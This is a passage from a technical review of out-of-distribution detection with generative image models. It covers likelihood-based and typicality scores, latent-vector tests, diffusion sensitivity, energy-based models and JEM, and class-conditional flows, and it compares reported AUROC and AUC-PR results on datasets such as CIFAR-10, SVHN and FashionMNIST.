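Typicality tests reject images whose likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. They use the score |log p(x) − m|, where m is the average log-likelihood of ID images. With the continuous flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, using this score instead of the raw likelihood raised the AUROC against SVHN from 10.5% to 79.0%, but lowered it against CelebA from 49.6% to 42.1%.

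The CelebA result shows that the test can fail when OOD likelihoods cluster near the in-distribution average. CIFAR-10 contains both very plain and very cluttered images, so its likelihoods are widely spread, while those of faces stay near the middle. If the two sets of log-likelihoods were Gaussian with the same mean, and the OOD set had half the standard deviation, the AUROC would be 29.5%. The test also rejected plain CIFAR-10 images first, because their likelihoods are the furthest above average.

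A version for flows replaces the likelihood with the length of the latent vector and measures how far that length is from the typical value, √d. Kim and Yoon tested this score with a residual flow and measured an AUROC of 93.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The AUROC fell to 0.6% on MNIST against FashionMNIST, where the likelihood alone reached 97.9%.

Likelihood regret, which Xiao, Yan and Amit proposed for VAEs, creates a reference model for each test image. It fine-tunes the trained model on that one image and measures how much the log-likelihood improves:

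regret(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p(x)

A large improvement suggests that the original model didn't fit the image well. Smoothness raises both terms, so much of its effect should cancel. Bomatter and colleagues note that the method needs no OOD data but requires extra optimisation steps for every image.

Kamkari and colleagues use their account of local intrinsic dimension to build a detector that flags images with high density but low local dimension. For a normalizing flow, estimating the dimension requires the full matrix of derivatives of the latent vector with respect to the image. For a 32 × 32 colour image, that matrix has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, about 9.4 million. Computing it is feasible for Glow but, according to Bomatter and colleagues, requires too much computation for modern continuous flows.

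### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

The entropy identity suggests making OOD inputs noisier to lower their likelihood, but a detector doesn't know which inputs are OOD. SPEM, the method of Kim and Yoon, uses a separate network to guess:

1. Pass the ID training images through a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, and store the resulting vectors.
2. Find the largest cosine similarity s between the test image's vector and any stored vector.
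3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4 · (1 − s) to the test image, and score the result by its likelihood under the flow.

With a residual flow, SPEM reached 99.2% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, 98.3% on CIFAR-10 against CelebA and 99.97% on SVHN against CIFAR-10. It therefore works in both directions, unlike the file-size correction. But the similarity s alone did at least as well as SPEM on nine of Kim and Yoon's ten dataset pairs, and trailed it by 0.03 points on the tenth.

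They tried to show that the flow contributes something by replacing s with random numbers that separate ID from OOD inputs only moderately, with an AUROC of about 76%. SPEM then reached 78 to 82%. But the ID data was SVHN, where the flow's likelihood without added noise reaches more than 99%, so the combination beat the weak similarity score but was far worse than that likelihood.

SPEM needs no labels for the ID data, but it uses a ResNet trained on ImageNet's class labels. SPEM's success is therefore better evidence for learned features than for correcting the likelihood. Kim and Yoon didn't test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the quality of those features would matter most.

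### Testing the latent vector

Signal in the Noise (SITN), a method by Bomatter and colleagues, tests each image's latent vector z instead of using the likelihood. A perfect continuous flow turns ID images into standard Gaussian noise, so the 3,072 numbers in z should look like independent draws from N(0, 1). SITN checks this with two statistics.

The first is the Anderson–Darling statistic, which compares the distribution of the numbers with a Gaussian. With D numbers sorted from smallest to largest as z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, ..., and Φ(z) as the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z, it is

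A = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

The second statistic measures repeating patterns in z. SITN takes the Fourier transform of z and divides the standard deviation of the power across frequencies by the mean power. Independent Gaussian noise gives a value near 1, while a repeating pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies and gives a higher value. SITN converts each statistic to its percentile among held-out ID images and uses the larger percentile as its score.

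SITN can detect inputs that typicality tests miss, such as the vector whose coordinates all equal 1. It also leaves out how much the flow stretches space around the image, which dominates Glow's likelihood.

| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% | 67.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 98.6% |
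| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | SVHN | 17.9% | 65.6% | 98.6% |

SITN performs best of the three on every pair here, and its score, unlike the likelihood, is not strongly related to PNG size within CIFAR-10. However, the flow fails to turn large areas of one colour, such as plain backgrounds, into proper noise, even in ID images, so SITN sometimes rejects simple CIFAR-10 photographs.

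It isn't clear that SITN responds to content. Many of the house numbers it rejected left checkerboard patterns in the latent vector, which could come from local pixel structure. It also detected JPEG compression of CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 97%, although compression is a covariate shift that leaves the objects unchanged. Bomatter and colleagues report no test against CIFAR-100.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* applies a related test to probabilistic circuits, density models built from sums and products of simpler distributions. The test averages the likelihoods at many points inside the circuit over a batch of inputs and compares these averages with the ones expected under the model. The expected averages can be computed exactly from the circuit, so the test needs no held-out ID data. The paper's experiments cover only tabular data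 and MNIST.

### Sensitivity inside a diffusion model

Diffusion detectors based on denoising error have their own version of the reversed ranking. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, prove that for an ideal denoiser trained on the ID data,

(average OOD error) − (average ID error) = (U_OOD − U_ID) + M

U_OOD is the error that the best denoiser for the OOD data would make on them, and U_ID is the equivalent for the ID data. M is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD images, and it is never negative. If the OOD images are much easier to denoise, U_ID can exceed U_OOD by more than M, which reverses the ranking. U plays the same role as entropy does for the likelihood.

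The detector's second signal is the sensitivity of the network's internal features. To measure it, the detector shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, records how an intermediate layer responds, and adds up the strength of the three dominant responses. It then puts sensitivity and denoising error on a common scale and takes their weighted average.

Javid and colleagues motivate using sensitivity with an example in which ID data lie on two parallel sheets and OOD data lie halfway between them. Heavy noise obscures which sheet a point came from, so the denoiser returns a point near the middle. This gives the OOD data a lower error than the ID data. But near the middle, a small shift towards either sheet changes the denoiser's output a lot, so sensitivity still identifies the OOD data.

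To choose the layer, the detector compares ID images with rotated and flipped copies and picks the layer whose sensitivity separates them best. Rotating an image by 90 degrees doesn't change how smooth it is, so this procedure favours layers that respond to something other than smoothness. This may partly explain the detector's results on CIFAR-100.

### New classes with familiar statistics

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar photographs of different classes, so removing shared statistics leaves only a small difference to detect. The next table gives AUROCs for this pair in both directions. EigenScore, another diffusion-based detector from 2026, uses the denoiser's uncertainty about the clean image. As before, the further the sum of the two AUROCs exceeds 100%, the more the score reflects the training data.

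| Method | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow likelihood (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | 51.7% | 49.2% | 100.9% |
| Minus PNG size (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | 57.3% | 44.1% | 101.4% |
| Typicality (Javid and colleagues) | 55.8% | 53.8% | 109.6% |
| Ratio to general Glow (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | 66.8% | 52.8% | 119.6% |
| Ratio with outlier loss (Schirrmeister and colleagues) | 84.5% | 59.8% | 144.3% |
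| EigenScore (Javid and colleagues) | 88.0% | 64.2% | 152.2% |
| DUO (Javid and colleagues) | 87.6% | 65.7% | 153.3% |

Subtracting file size helps a lot with SVHN but adds almost nothing here. Taking the ratio to a matched model adds more, so p_in contains a little information specific to CIFAR-10. The diffusion detectors do better than the outlier loss without any negative examples, which shows that a model trained without labels can learn features that separate these datasets. But the likelihood and the denoising error reflect these features poorly. For example, a detector based only on denoising error reached 61.8% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

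No method in the table gets far above 65% when CIFAR-100 is the ID data. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable because, as Serrà and colleagues note, some classes of animals and vehicles overlap between the two datasets. The rest arises because CIFAR-100 photographs differ in class, viewpoint, colour and background, and nothing in the unlabelled data makes a new class a more important difference than a new background.

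## Energy-based models with and without class labels

A normalizing flow must be invertible, so its latent vector retains every detail of an image, including noise and fine texture. An energy-based model (EBM) need not be invertible. Its network can be an ordinary image classifier with a single output, so it can discard any detail. Researchers therefore hoped that EBMs would detect unfamiliar images better than flows. Without class labels, their advantage was small and inconsistent. Adding labels helped a lot on some datasets but hardly at all on others.

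One reason for doubt is that training does little to make an EBM discard detail. If the energy ignored pixel noise, a clean photograph and a noisy copy would get the same density, and the model would put most of its probability on noisy images. To fit the data well, an EBM has to respond to smoothness, just as a flow does.

### Three ways to train an energy

Lowering the energy of the training images raises their density only if the energy of other images doesn't also fall, because the normalizing constant Z is an integral over all possible images. Each of the following methods avoids computing Z.

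Contrastive divergence estimates the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the network's weights θ:

∇_θ log p(x) = (average of ∇_θ E(x′) over samples x′ from the model) − ∇_θ E(x)

Each training step lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. To draw a sample, the method starts from noise or an earlier sample, then repeatedly moves downhill in energy while adding a little noise. This procedure, Langevin dynamics, is exact only in the limit of infinitely many tiny steps, but practitioners often use 20 to 100. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained with such short runs can generate realistic images, but that sampling from the same networks for longer produces very different ones. They conclude that these networks don't approximate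 the density of the training data.

Sliced score matching needs no samples. Elflein (2021) derives it in a master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*. The method fits the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image, s(x) = ∇ₓ log p(x) = −∇ₓE(x). Z drops out because it is the same for every image. The loss is the average, over training images x and random directions v, of

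vᵀ(∇ₓs(x))v + ½‖s(x)‖²

The first term is low where the log-density curves downwards along v, and the second is smallest where the log-density is flat. Together they place training images near peaks. The loss depends only on the energy around the training images, so it does not directly lower the density elsewhere.

VERA, short for Variational Entropy Regularized Approximate maximum likelihood, trains a second network to supply the samples. It comes from Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for me*, and relies on the identity

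log Z = max over q of [average of −E(x) over samples from q, plus H(q)]

where H(q) is the entropy of q. The second network, a generator, produces samples from q. It learns to generate varied images with low energy, while the EBM learns to raise the energy of those images and lower that of real ones. Without the entropy term, the generator could concentrate on a few images with the lowest energy.

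Grathwohl and colleagues also compared how well these methods fit a density. They trained a small flow on MNIST with each method, because a flow's exact likelihood can be computed. Its average test log-likelihood was −791 after ordinary maximum-likelihood training, −1,138 with VERA, −2,039 with sliced score matching and −4,207 with contrastive divergence. The samples used in contrastive divergence resembled the data, but exact samples from the trained model did not. An EBM's success at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that it has learned the density of its training data.

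### The first results without labels

Du and Mordatch (2019) made the early case for EBMs in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*. They trained an EBM on CIFAR-10 with contrastive divergence and no labels, then compared its AUROCs with those of two other density models.

| OOD data | PixelCNN++ | Glow | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Textures | 33% | 27% | 48% |
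| Constant images | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blends of two CIFAR-10 images | 71% | 59% | 70% |
| Average | 47% | 42% | 62% |

The EBM has the best average, but it still ranks constant images above photographs in 70% of comparisons and does slightly worse than chance on textures. It has the same bias toward simple images as the other models, but a weaker one.

Du and Mordatch suggest that the improvement occurs because sampling during training helps find and remove regions that wrongly have low energy, and because the network can evaluate the whole image at once instead of predicting it piece by piece.

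Other label-free EBMs gave conflicting results. *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) trained a model on CIFAR-10 that assigned lower energy, and so higher density, to SVHN than to its own training images. *Improved Contrastive Divergence Training of Energy Based Models* (2020) reached an AUROC of 91% at separating the same two datasets. The second paper attributes this to wider exploration during sampling, which would remove more regions of wrongly low energy. Whatever the cause, an EBM can rank CIFAR-10 above SVHN without labels.

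### Turning a classifier into a density model

A classifier with K classes gives an image K numbers, f₁(x) to f_K(x), called class scores or logits. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, show that the same scores can define a density over images. The result is the joint energy model (JEM):

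1. Define a joint density of images and labels, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z.
2. Add it up over the classes to get the density of the image alone, p(x) = Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Z.
3. Compare this with the definition of an EBM. The energy must be E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax formula, so the network still works as a classifier.

The density uses information that classification leaves free. Suppose an image has class scores 5, 1 and 0. The first class then has probability 97.6%, and the energy is −5.02. Adding 3 to every score leaves the class probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy to −8.02, which makes the image's unnormalized density 20 times as high. Labels alone can't determine this common level, so JEM also trains the density. Its loss for a labelled image is

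−log p(x) − γ · log p(y | x)

The first term requires one of the three EBM training methods. The second is the ordinary classification loss, and γ sets its weight. With γ = 1, the total loss is −log p(x, y). As γ grows, training approaches that of an ordinary classifier. Labels can help detection because both terms share one network, so the density can also depend on the features that separate cats from trucks.

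Grathwohl and colleagues trained p(x) with contrastive divergence, using a sampler that departs from proper Langevin dynamics. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, but its step size calls for about 1.4. With so little noise, the sampler moves almost straight towards low-energy images. It could therefore reach regions with high density but almost no probability, which a correct sampler would hardly ever visit, and training would then raise the energy of those regions. This could improve detection while making the energy a worse estimate of the true density.

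Training JEM to model the density also lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images to 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary classifier of similar design. It made training diverge regularly, so Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart it with lower learning rates or more regularization.

### Is density training necessary?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, skip the density term and compute the energy −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) from an ordinary trained classifier. They compare it with a common baseline, the highest class probability, for which

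log maxₖ p(k | x) = E(x) + maxₖ fₖ(x)

Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum score, so the two terms partly cancel. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image had highest class probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

Using the energy instead of the highest class probability as the OOD score lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on SVHN and textures.

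The next table combines AUROCs from Grathwohl and colleagues and, in its last row, Liu and colleagues. CIFAR-10 is the ID data throughout.

| Model | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, no labels | Density | 5% | 55% | 57% |
| EBM of Du and Mordatch | Density | 63% | 50% | 70% |
| JEM | Density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM | Highest class probability | 89% | 87% | 79% |
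| Ordinary classifier | Highest class probability | 93% | 85% | 62% |
| Ordinary classifier | Energy | 91% | 87% | 78% |

JEM's density improves on the earlier EBM's most when the out-of-distribution set is CIFAR-100, whose images differ from the training images mainly in class. Grathwohl and colleagues suggest labels as one possible explanation. The two models also differ in their networks and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels.

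JEM's class probabilities detect all three datasets better than its density does. The energy of an ordinary classifier, which has no density training, also detects them better than JEM's density. Training on labels produced features that separate these datasets, but JEM's density separates them less well than those features allow.

Liu and colleagues argue that a classifier's energy is aligned with the density of the inputs because classification training lowers the energy of ID images. Their gradient formula casts doubt on this. A training step raises the correct class's score in proportion to 1 − p(y | x) and lowers every other class's score in proportion to that class's probability. These changes sum to zero, so the loss never directly changes the average score. The loss doesn't make the energy a log-density, though the energy can still be useful for detection because familiar images often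 produce one large class score.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the classifier to give images from the Tiny Images dataset high energy, which raised the AUROC to 99% on SVHN and 94% on CIFAR-100. That result depends on examples of unfamiliar images as well as class labels.

### Separating the effect of labels

To find out what labels contribute, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, trained similar networks with and without them. They used all three EBM training methods and four ID datasets:

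| ID data | Natural OOD data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, CelebA, LSUN, SVHN, Textures |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, KMNIST (Japanese characters), NotMNIST (letters) |
| Segment (tabular) | One class left out of training |
| Sensorless Drive (tabular) | Two classes left out of training |

They also tested "non-natural" inputs, namely random noise and inputs with a single constant value. For the image models, they added real images with pixel values left at 0 to 255 instead of rescaled to the normal range.

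The image EBMs used WideResNet-10-2, a much smaller network than JEM's WideResNet-28-10. The tabular EBMs used five fully connected layers. The study compared these EBMs with flows (Glow for images and radial flows for tabular data) and with the energy of an ordinary classifier.

The study reports AUC-PR with ID inputs as the positive class, so it measures what share of the most familiar-looking inputs are ID. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, guessing gives 50% and a completely reversed ranking gives the minimum, 1 − log 2, or 30.7%. Several of the study's scores equal this minimum to two decimal places, which suggests that its test sets were balanced.

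The first experiment trained the EBMs without labels. Compared with the flows, AUC-PR was on average 11.9% higher for EBMs trained with contrastive divergence, 4.3% higher with VERA and 4.3% lower with sliced score matching. Elflein and colleagues conclude that the freedom to discard dimensions has only a minor effect on detection.

These modest gains over flows depend on averaging relative improvements, which gives most weight to datasets where the flow scored badly. On SVHN, for example, contrastive divergence scored 60.7% and Glow 31.6%, which counts as a 92% improvement. If we average the raw scores over the ten natural OOD datasets instead, the flows come first with 67.6%, followed by VERA with 64.3%, contrastive divergence with 61.6% and sliced score matching with 59.0%.

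The results also varied greatly between runs. The standard deviation of that 60.7% was 24.6 points, and VERA's scores on the three FashionMNIST pairs had standard deviations of 21 to 22 points. A difference of a few percent between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Adding the label loss

In the second experiment, Elflein and colleagues turned the EBMs into JEMs by adding the classification loss with γ = 1. AUC-PR rose by an average of 29.61% on natural OOD data and fell by 11.74% on non-natural data. The table breaks down these relative changes. CD stands for contrastive divergence and SSM for sliced score matching.

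| ID data | Natural: CD | SSM | VERA | Non-natural: CD | SSM | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −10.8% | +7.3% | −1.2% | −9.1% | −27.9% | −3.0% |
| FashionMNIST | +92.3% | +51.2% | +34.1% | −0.5% | −20.5% | −17.3% |
| Segment | +1.9% | +25.9% | +5.0% | +0.9% | −21.9% | −0.6% |
| Sensorless Drive | +29.7% | +22.1% | +97.9% | 0.0% | −40.7% | +0.1% |

The FashionMNIST row is recalculated from the study's individual scores. The study's summary lists the first entry as +47.17%, but the individual scores give 92.3%, and the reported average is correct only if that entry is 92.3%.

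The natural gain comes entirely from FashionMNIST and the tabular data. On CIFAR-10, the changes were −10.82%, +7.33% and −1.16%, an average of −1.6%, compared with an average of +40% on the other three datasets. Labels therefore gave no overall benefit on the only colour photographs in the study.

The CIFAR-10 average combines results that vary by test set and training method. Against CIFAR-100, labels raised AUC-PR from 53.8% to 62.7% with sliced score matching and from 56.0% to 61.4% with VERA, but AUC-PR stayed near 50% with contrastive divergence. All three labelled models scored between 38% and 47% against SVHN (images of house numbers) and between 36% and 47% against textures. If the test sets were balanced, the labelled models still ranked SVHN and texture images above CIFAR-10 images more often than not.

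FashionMNIST may be a much easier case. A network that can tell shirts from shoes probably has shape features that also distinguish letters and digits from clothing. A very small network may not learn equally useful features from CIFAR-10 while also learning the density. The study doesn't test this explanation, and a larger network might give a different result.

Model selection probably inflated the scores too. Elflein and colleagues selected models by their AUC-PR on validation images from some of the OOD datasets, including CIFAR-100 and CelebA for CIFAR-10, and MNIST and KMNIST for FashionMNIST. Someone building a real detector would not have these images. In another experiment in the thesis, Elflein selected a JEM by classification accuracy instead, and it averaged 69% on the three natural FashionMNIST pairs, compared with 92% for the JEM trained with contrastive divergence in the label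 experiment. The two models may also have differed in other settings.

### Why labels can hurt far from the data

Elflein and colleagues found that increasing γ made non-natural images harder to detect. At high values of γ, the density rose exponentially as inputs moved further from the training data. They relate this to a theorem about classifiers from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

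ReLU networks, which include most image classifiers, are piecewise linear. They divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. A ray from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from there each class score changes at a constant rate. Hein and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the probability of one class approaches 100% along almost every ray.

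The class probabilities depend only on the differences between the rates at which the scores change, but whether the density rises too depends on the rates themselves. In one example, two networks have two classes each. Per unit of distance, the scores change by +0.3 and −0.1 in network A, and by −0.1 and −0.5 in network B.

| Distance | Highest class probability, A and B | Unnormalized density, A | Unnormalized density, B |
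|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 20 | 0.37 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 0.000045 |

The classification loss is the same for both networks on these inputs, but network A gives them an exponentially growing density. If this growth continues, Z is infinite and the energy doesn't define a probability distribution. Only the density term of JEM's loss can favour network B, and a large γ reduces the relative weight of that term.

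In the thesis, Elflein prevents the growth by making all the weights in the last layer negative. The layer's inputs have passed through a ReLU, so they can't be negative, and every class score must eventually fall along almost any ray, as in network B. With sliced score matching and labels, this constraint moved the change on non-natural data from −27.94% to +48.34% for CIFAR-10 and from −20.26% to +78.07% for FashionMNIST.

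The gain on natural CIFAR-10 data also rose, from 7.33% to 40.96%. Elflein notes that behaviour far from the data can't explain this rise, and suggests that the constraint also regularizes training. The poor CIFAR-10 results in the label experiment may therefore be due to how the study trained its JEMs rather than a limit on how much labels can help.

Growth far from the data explains only part of the loss on non-natural inputs. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. The unscaled images are the clearest exception, with values up to 255, yet labels improved VERA's detection of them from 63.5% to 92.1% for CIFAR-10 and from 72.4% to 100% for FashionMNIST. VERA's losses came mostly from noise, which stays much closer to the normal range.

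Nearly all the large losses on non-natural data occurred with sliced score matching, where the average change was −28%, compared with −2% for contrastive divergence and −5% for VERA. A likely reason is that sliced score matching uses only the energy around training images. The other two methods also raise the energy of sampled images, which can stop the density from growing where those samples fall.

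### Training on a classifier's features

In the third experiment, which covered only the two image datasets, Elflein and colleagues instead used labels to train an ordinary classifier. They then trained the EBMs on the output of its convolutional layers, without any label loss. AUC-PR rose by 53.65% on average for natural data and by 10.98% for non-natural data, relative to EBMs trained on pixels.

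The table gives the average AUC-PR over the natural OOD datasets for each way of using labels.

| ID data | Training method | No labels | Label loss | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive divergence | 57.1% | 48.9% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sliced score matching | 51.8% | 55.7% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | VERA | 56.2% | 56.1% | 78.7% |
| FashionMNIST | Contrastive divergence | 53.0% | 91.8% | 90.5% |
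| FashionMNIST | Sliced score matching | 61.4% | 92.6% | 96.6% |
| FashionMNIST | VERA | 74.0% | 98.8% | 84.6% |

On CIFAR-10, classifier features gave a large improvement with every training method, while the label loss gave almost no improvement. This is probably because a JEM still models pixels, and a good pixel density depends mostly on local structure, whereas an EBM trained on features doesn't have to model any detail that the classifier has already discarded.

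The smaller size of the feature vectors can't explain much of the gain, because for FashionMNIST each vector had 640 numbers and each image had 784 pixels. The classifier itself wasn't an especially good detector either. Detection using its energy averaged 55.8% on the five CIFAR-10 pairs, so fitting a density to its features used information that its class scores had lost.

The result for non-natural data is less reliable. One large gain, 59.59% for FashionMNIST with sliced score matching, accounts for most of the 10.98% average, and the other five changes average about 1%. Some inputs became much harder to detect. AUC-PR fell from 100% to 35.8% for unscaled images with contrastive divergence on FashionMNIST features, and from 100% to 36.2% for noise with VERA on CIFAR-10 features.

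### Bottlenecks and smoothness

In the fourth experiment, Elflein and colleagues tried to obtain similar features without labels. After each block of the EBM, they inserted layers that compressed the features to a fifth of their size, following Kirichenko and colleagues, who had narrowed the networks inside a flow. They report gains on natural data for every training method, ranging from 15% to 20% for CIFAR-10 and from 2% to 68% for FashionMNIST.

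The individual scores don't support the CIFAR-10 figures. For a bottleneck of the same width, they give average changes of −1.8% with contrastive divergence, +2.2% with sliced score matching and −0.7% with VERA. On FashionMNIST, they still show gains of 38%, 2% and 8%, respectively. Bottlenecks may therefore help with simple grey images, but the evidence that they help with photographs is weak.

Elflein and colleagues also tested whether the energy varies with smoothness. They adapted Serrà and colleagues' block-averaging test, scoring 1,000 noise images for each block size. EBMs trained without labels gave higher density to smoother images, while the density from the model trained with labels barely changed. The test still can't separate the effect of smoothness from that of contrast, but it shows that labels changed how the model responded to local statistics.

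In another test, they altered FashionMNIST images to maximize their density under each model. The items of clothing became almost indistinguishable when the model was trained without labels, but mostly remained recognisable as members of their class when it was trained with them.

Results on constant images suggest that labels don't remove the preference for simple images in general. For the labelled models trained on CIFAR-10, AUC-PR against constant images was 31.3% with contrastive divergence, 37.8% with sliced score matching and 31.7% with VERA. If the test sets were balanced, the lowest possible score is 30.7%, so the contrastive divergence and VERA models ranked almost every constant image above almost every photograph.

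The study is a short workshop paper, but later work supports its conclusion about EBMs trained without labels. Guth and colleagues' ImageNet model, an EBM that fits photographs better than Glow does, also assigns higher density to simpler images.

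## Class-conditional density models

If each class y has its own density p(x | y), an image that fits no class well might stand out more, because a single class, such as horses, varies less than CIFAR-10 as a whole.

In a flow, the usual method is to give each class its own Gaussian in the latent space:

log p(x | y) = log N(f(x); μ_y, I) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|

All classes share the network f, but each has its own centre μ_y. The label therefore changes only the Gaussian term and not the determinant, which almost entirely decides how Glow ranks images. *Glow* (2018), which introduced the model, used class-dependent Gaussians only at the last scale of its class-conditional version and added a classification loss with a weight of 0.01.

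### The most that scoring by class can change

Suppose the K classes are equally common. The density of the data as a whole is then the average of the class densities:

p(x) = [p(x | 1) + p(x | 2) + ... + p(x | K)] / K

The largest of K numbers is at least their average, so the best class density is at least p(x). Densities can't be negative, so the largest is also at most their sum, which is K · p(x). For every image x, familiar or not,

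p(x) ≤ max_y p(x | y) ≤ K · p(x)

Scoring by the best class instead of by p(x) therefore raises the log-likelihood by between 0 and log₂ K bits. By Bayes' rule, the exact amount is log₂ K + log₂ max_y p(y | x). The increase is log₂ K bits for an image that clearly belongs to one class and zero for an image that fits all classes equally.

Scoring by class can correct at most log₂ K bits, which is 3.3 bits for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 6.6 bits for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The original Glow uses 3.35 bits for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, or about 10,300 bits per image. Nalisnick and colleagues measured an advantage of about 3,300 bits for SVHN over CIFAR-10, a thousand times the CIFAR-10 limit.

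The effect on AUROC is just as small. Scoring by class can reverse the order of two images only if their log-likelihoods differ by at most 3.3 bits. If the ID and OOD log-likelihoods are both Gaussian with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension, the AUROC changes by at most 0.06 percentage points.

This argument compares two scores computed from the same class densities, so it doesn't limit how much a model trained with labels can differ from one trained without them. To improve detection, labels have to change the densities the model learns.

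The bound only partly applies to one scoring rule. Ding and colleagues, working with learned features, condition a diffusion model on the label a classifier predicts. If the classifier picks a class that fits badly, p(x | y) can be arbitrarily far below p(x). This would help if unfamiliar images had much lower density under the predicted class than under the best-fitting class. On pixels, however, conditioning on the wrong label changes the density little.

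### What a label is worth in training

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* why training does little to make a flow learn the classes. The loss for a labelled image is the same as JEM's with γ = 1, the sum of −log p(x) and −log p(y | x). If a model ignores the classes and gives each one a probability of 1/K, the second term is log₂ K bits. Perfect knowledge of the classes would reduce this term to zero, but on CIFAR-10 that would lower the loss by only 3.3 bits per image, or 0.001 bits per dimension. A slightly better prediction of every pixel lowers it far more.

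Labels have little effect on the likelihood in autoregressive models. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016) calculates that an ImageNet label carries about 0.003 bits per dimension for a 32 × 32 image. Adding labels did not change the log-likelihood much, but the generated images looked much better. In *PixelCNN++*, Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) found a slightly worse fit on CIFAR-10 with labels, at 2.94 bits per dimension against 2.92 without. They report that overfitting was harder to prevent in the class-conditional model. The difference amounts to 61 bits per image, about 18 times the most that a label could have contributed. Yet the images that the class-conditional model generated for different classes looked clearly different.

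Fetaya and colleagues measured the same conflict in a version of Glow with one Gaussian per class. They assigned each image to the class under which it had the highest density.

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per dimension | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional likelihood | 56.8% | 3.47 | 96.9% | 0.95 |
| With a classification loss | 83.2% | 3.54 | 99.0% | 1.10 |
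| With separate latent dimensions for the class | 84.0% | 3.53 | 99.3% | 1.00 |

The second row adds a classification loss, −log p(y | x), to a likelihood loss divided by the number of dimensions. Dividing only the likelihood loss gives the label about 3,000 times its natural weight on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rises by 26 points, but the fit worsens by 0.07 bits per dimension, or 215 bits per image. The third row reserves a small part of the latent vector for the class, which slightly reduces the conflict between accuracy and fit.

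### Accurate classes with unhelpful densities

A flow can classify well even if its densities barely depend on the class. With ten classes, a log-density only about 20 bits higher under the correct class than under each of the others is enough to give the correct class a probability of 99.999%. Fetaya and colleagues compared each test image's likelihood under its correct class with its likelihood under the best wrong class. The gap was much smaller than the variation in likelihood between images, so a threshold on likelihood can't detect that an image has the wrong label.

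They also blended pairs of images from different classes, fading gradually from one to the other. A blend of a horse and a truck belongs to neither class, so a useful class-conditional model should give it a low density. The model did so on MNIST, where only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs had every blend pass the detection threshold.

On CIFAR-10, every blend from 1,179 pairs passed the threshold, and the blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real images. The threshold wasn't especially loose, since it rejected 21.4% of real test images. However, Fetaya and colleagues used only pairs in which both original images had passed it. Averaging two photographs tends to smooth out their texture, which would explain why the likelihood did not fall.

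To find out why MNIST and CIFAR-10 behave differently, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. A flow trained on these images with the classification loss still classified 98% of them correctly, but its fit worsened from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per dimension. It now gave blends the same likelihood as real images, as on CIFAR-10. Poor classification therefore can't explain why the densities fail.

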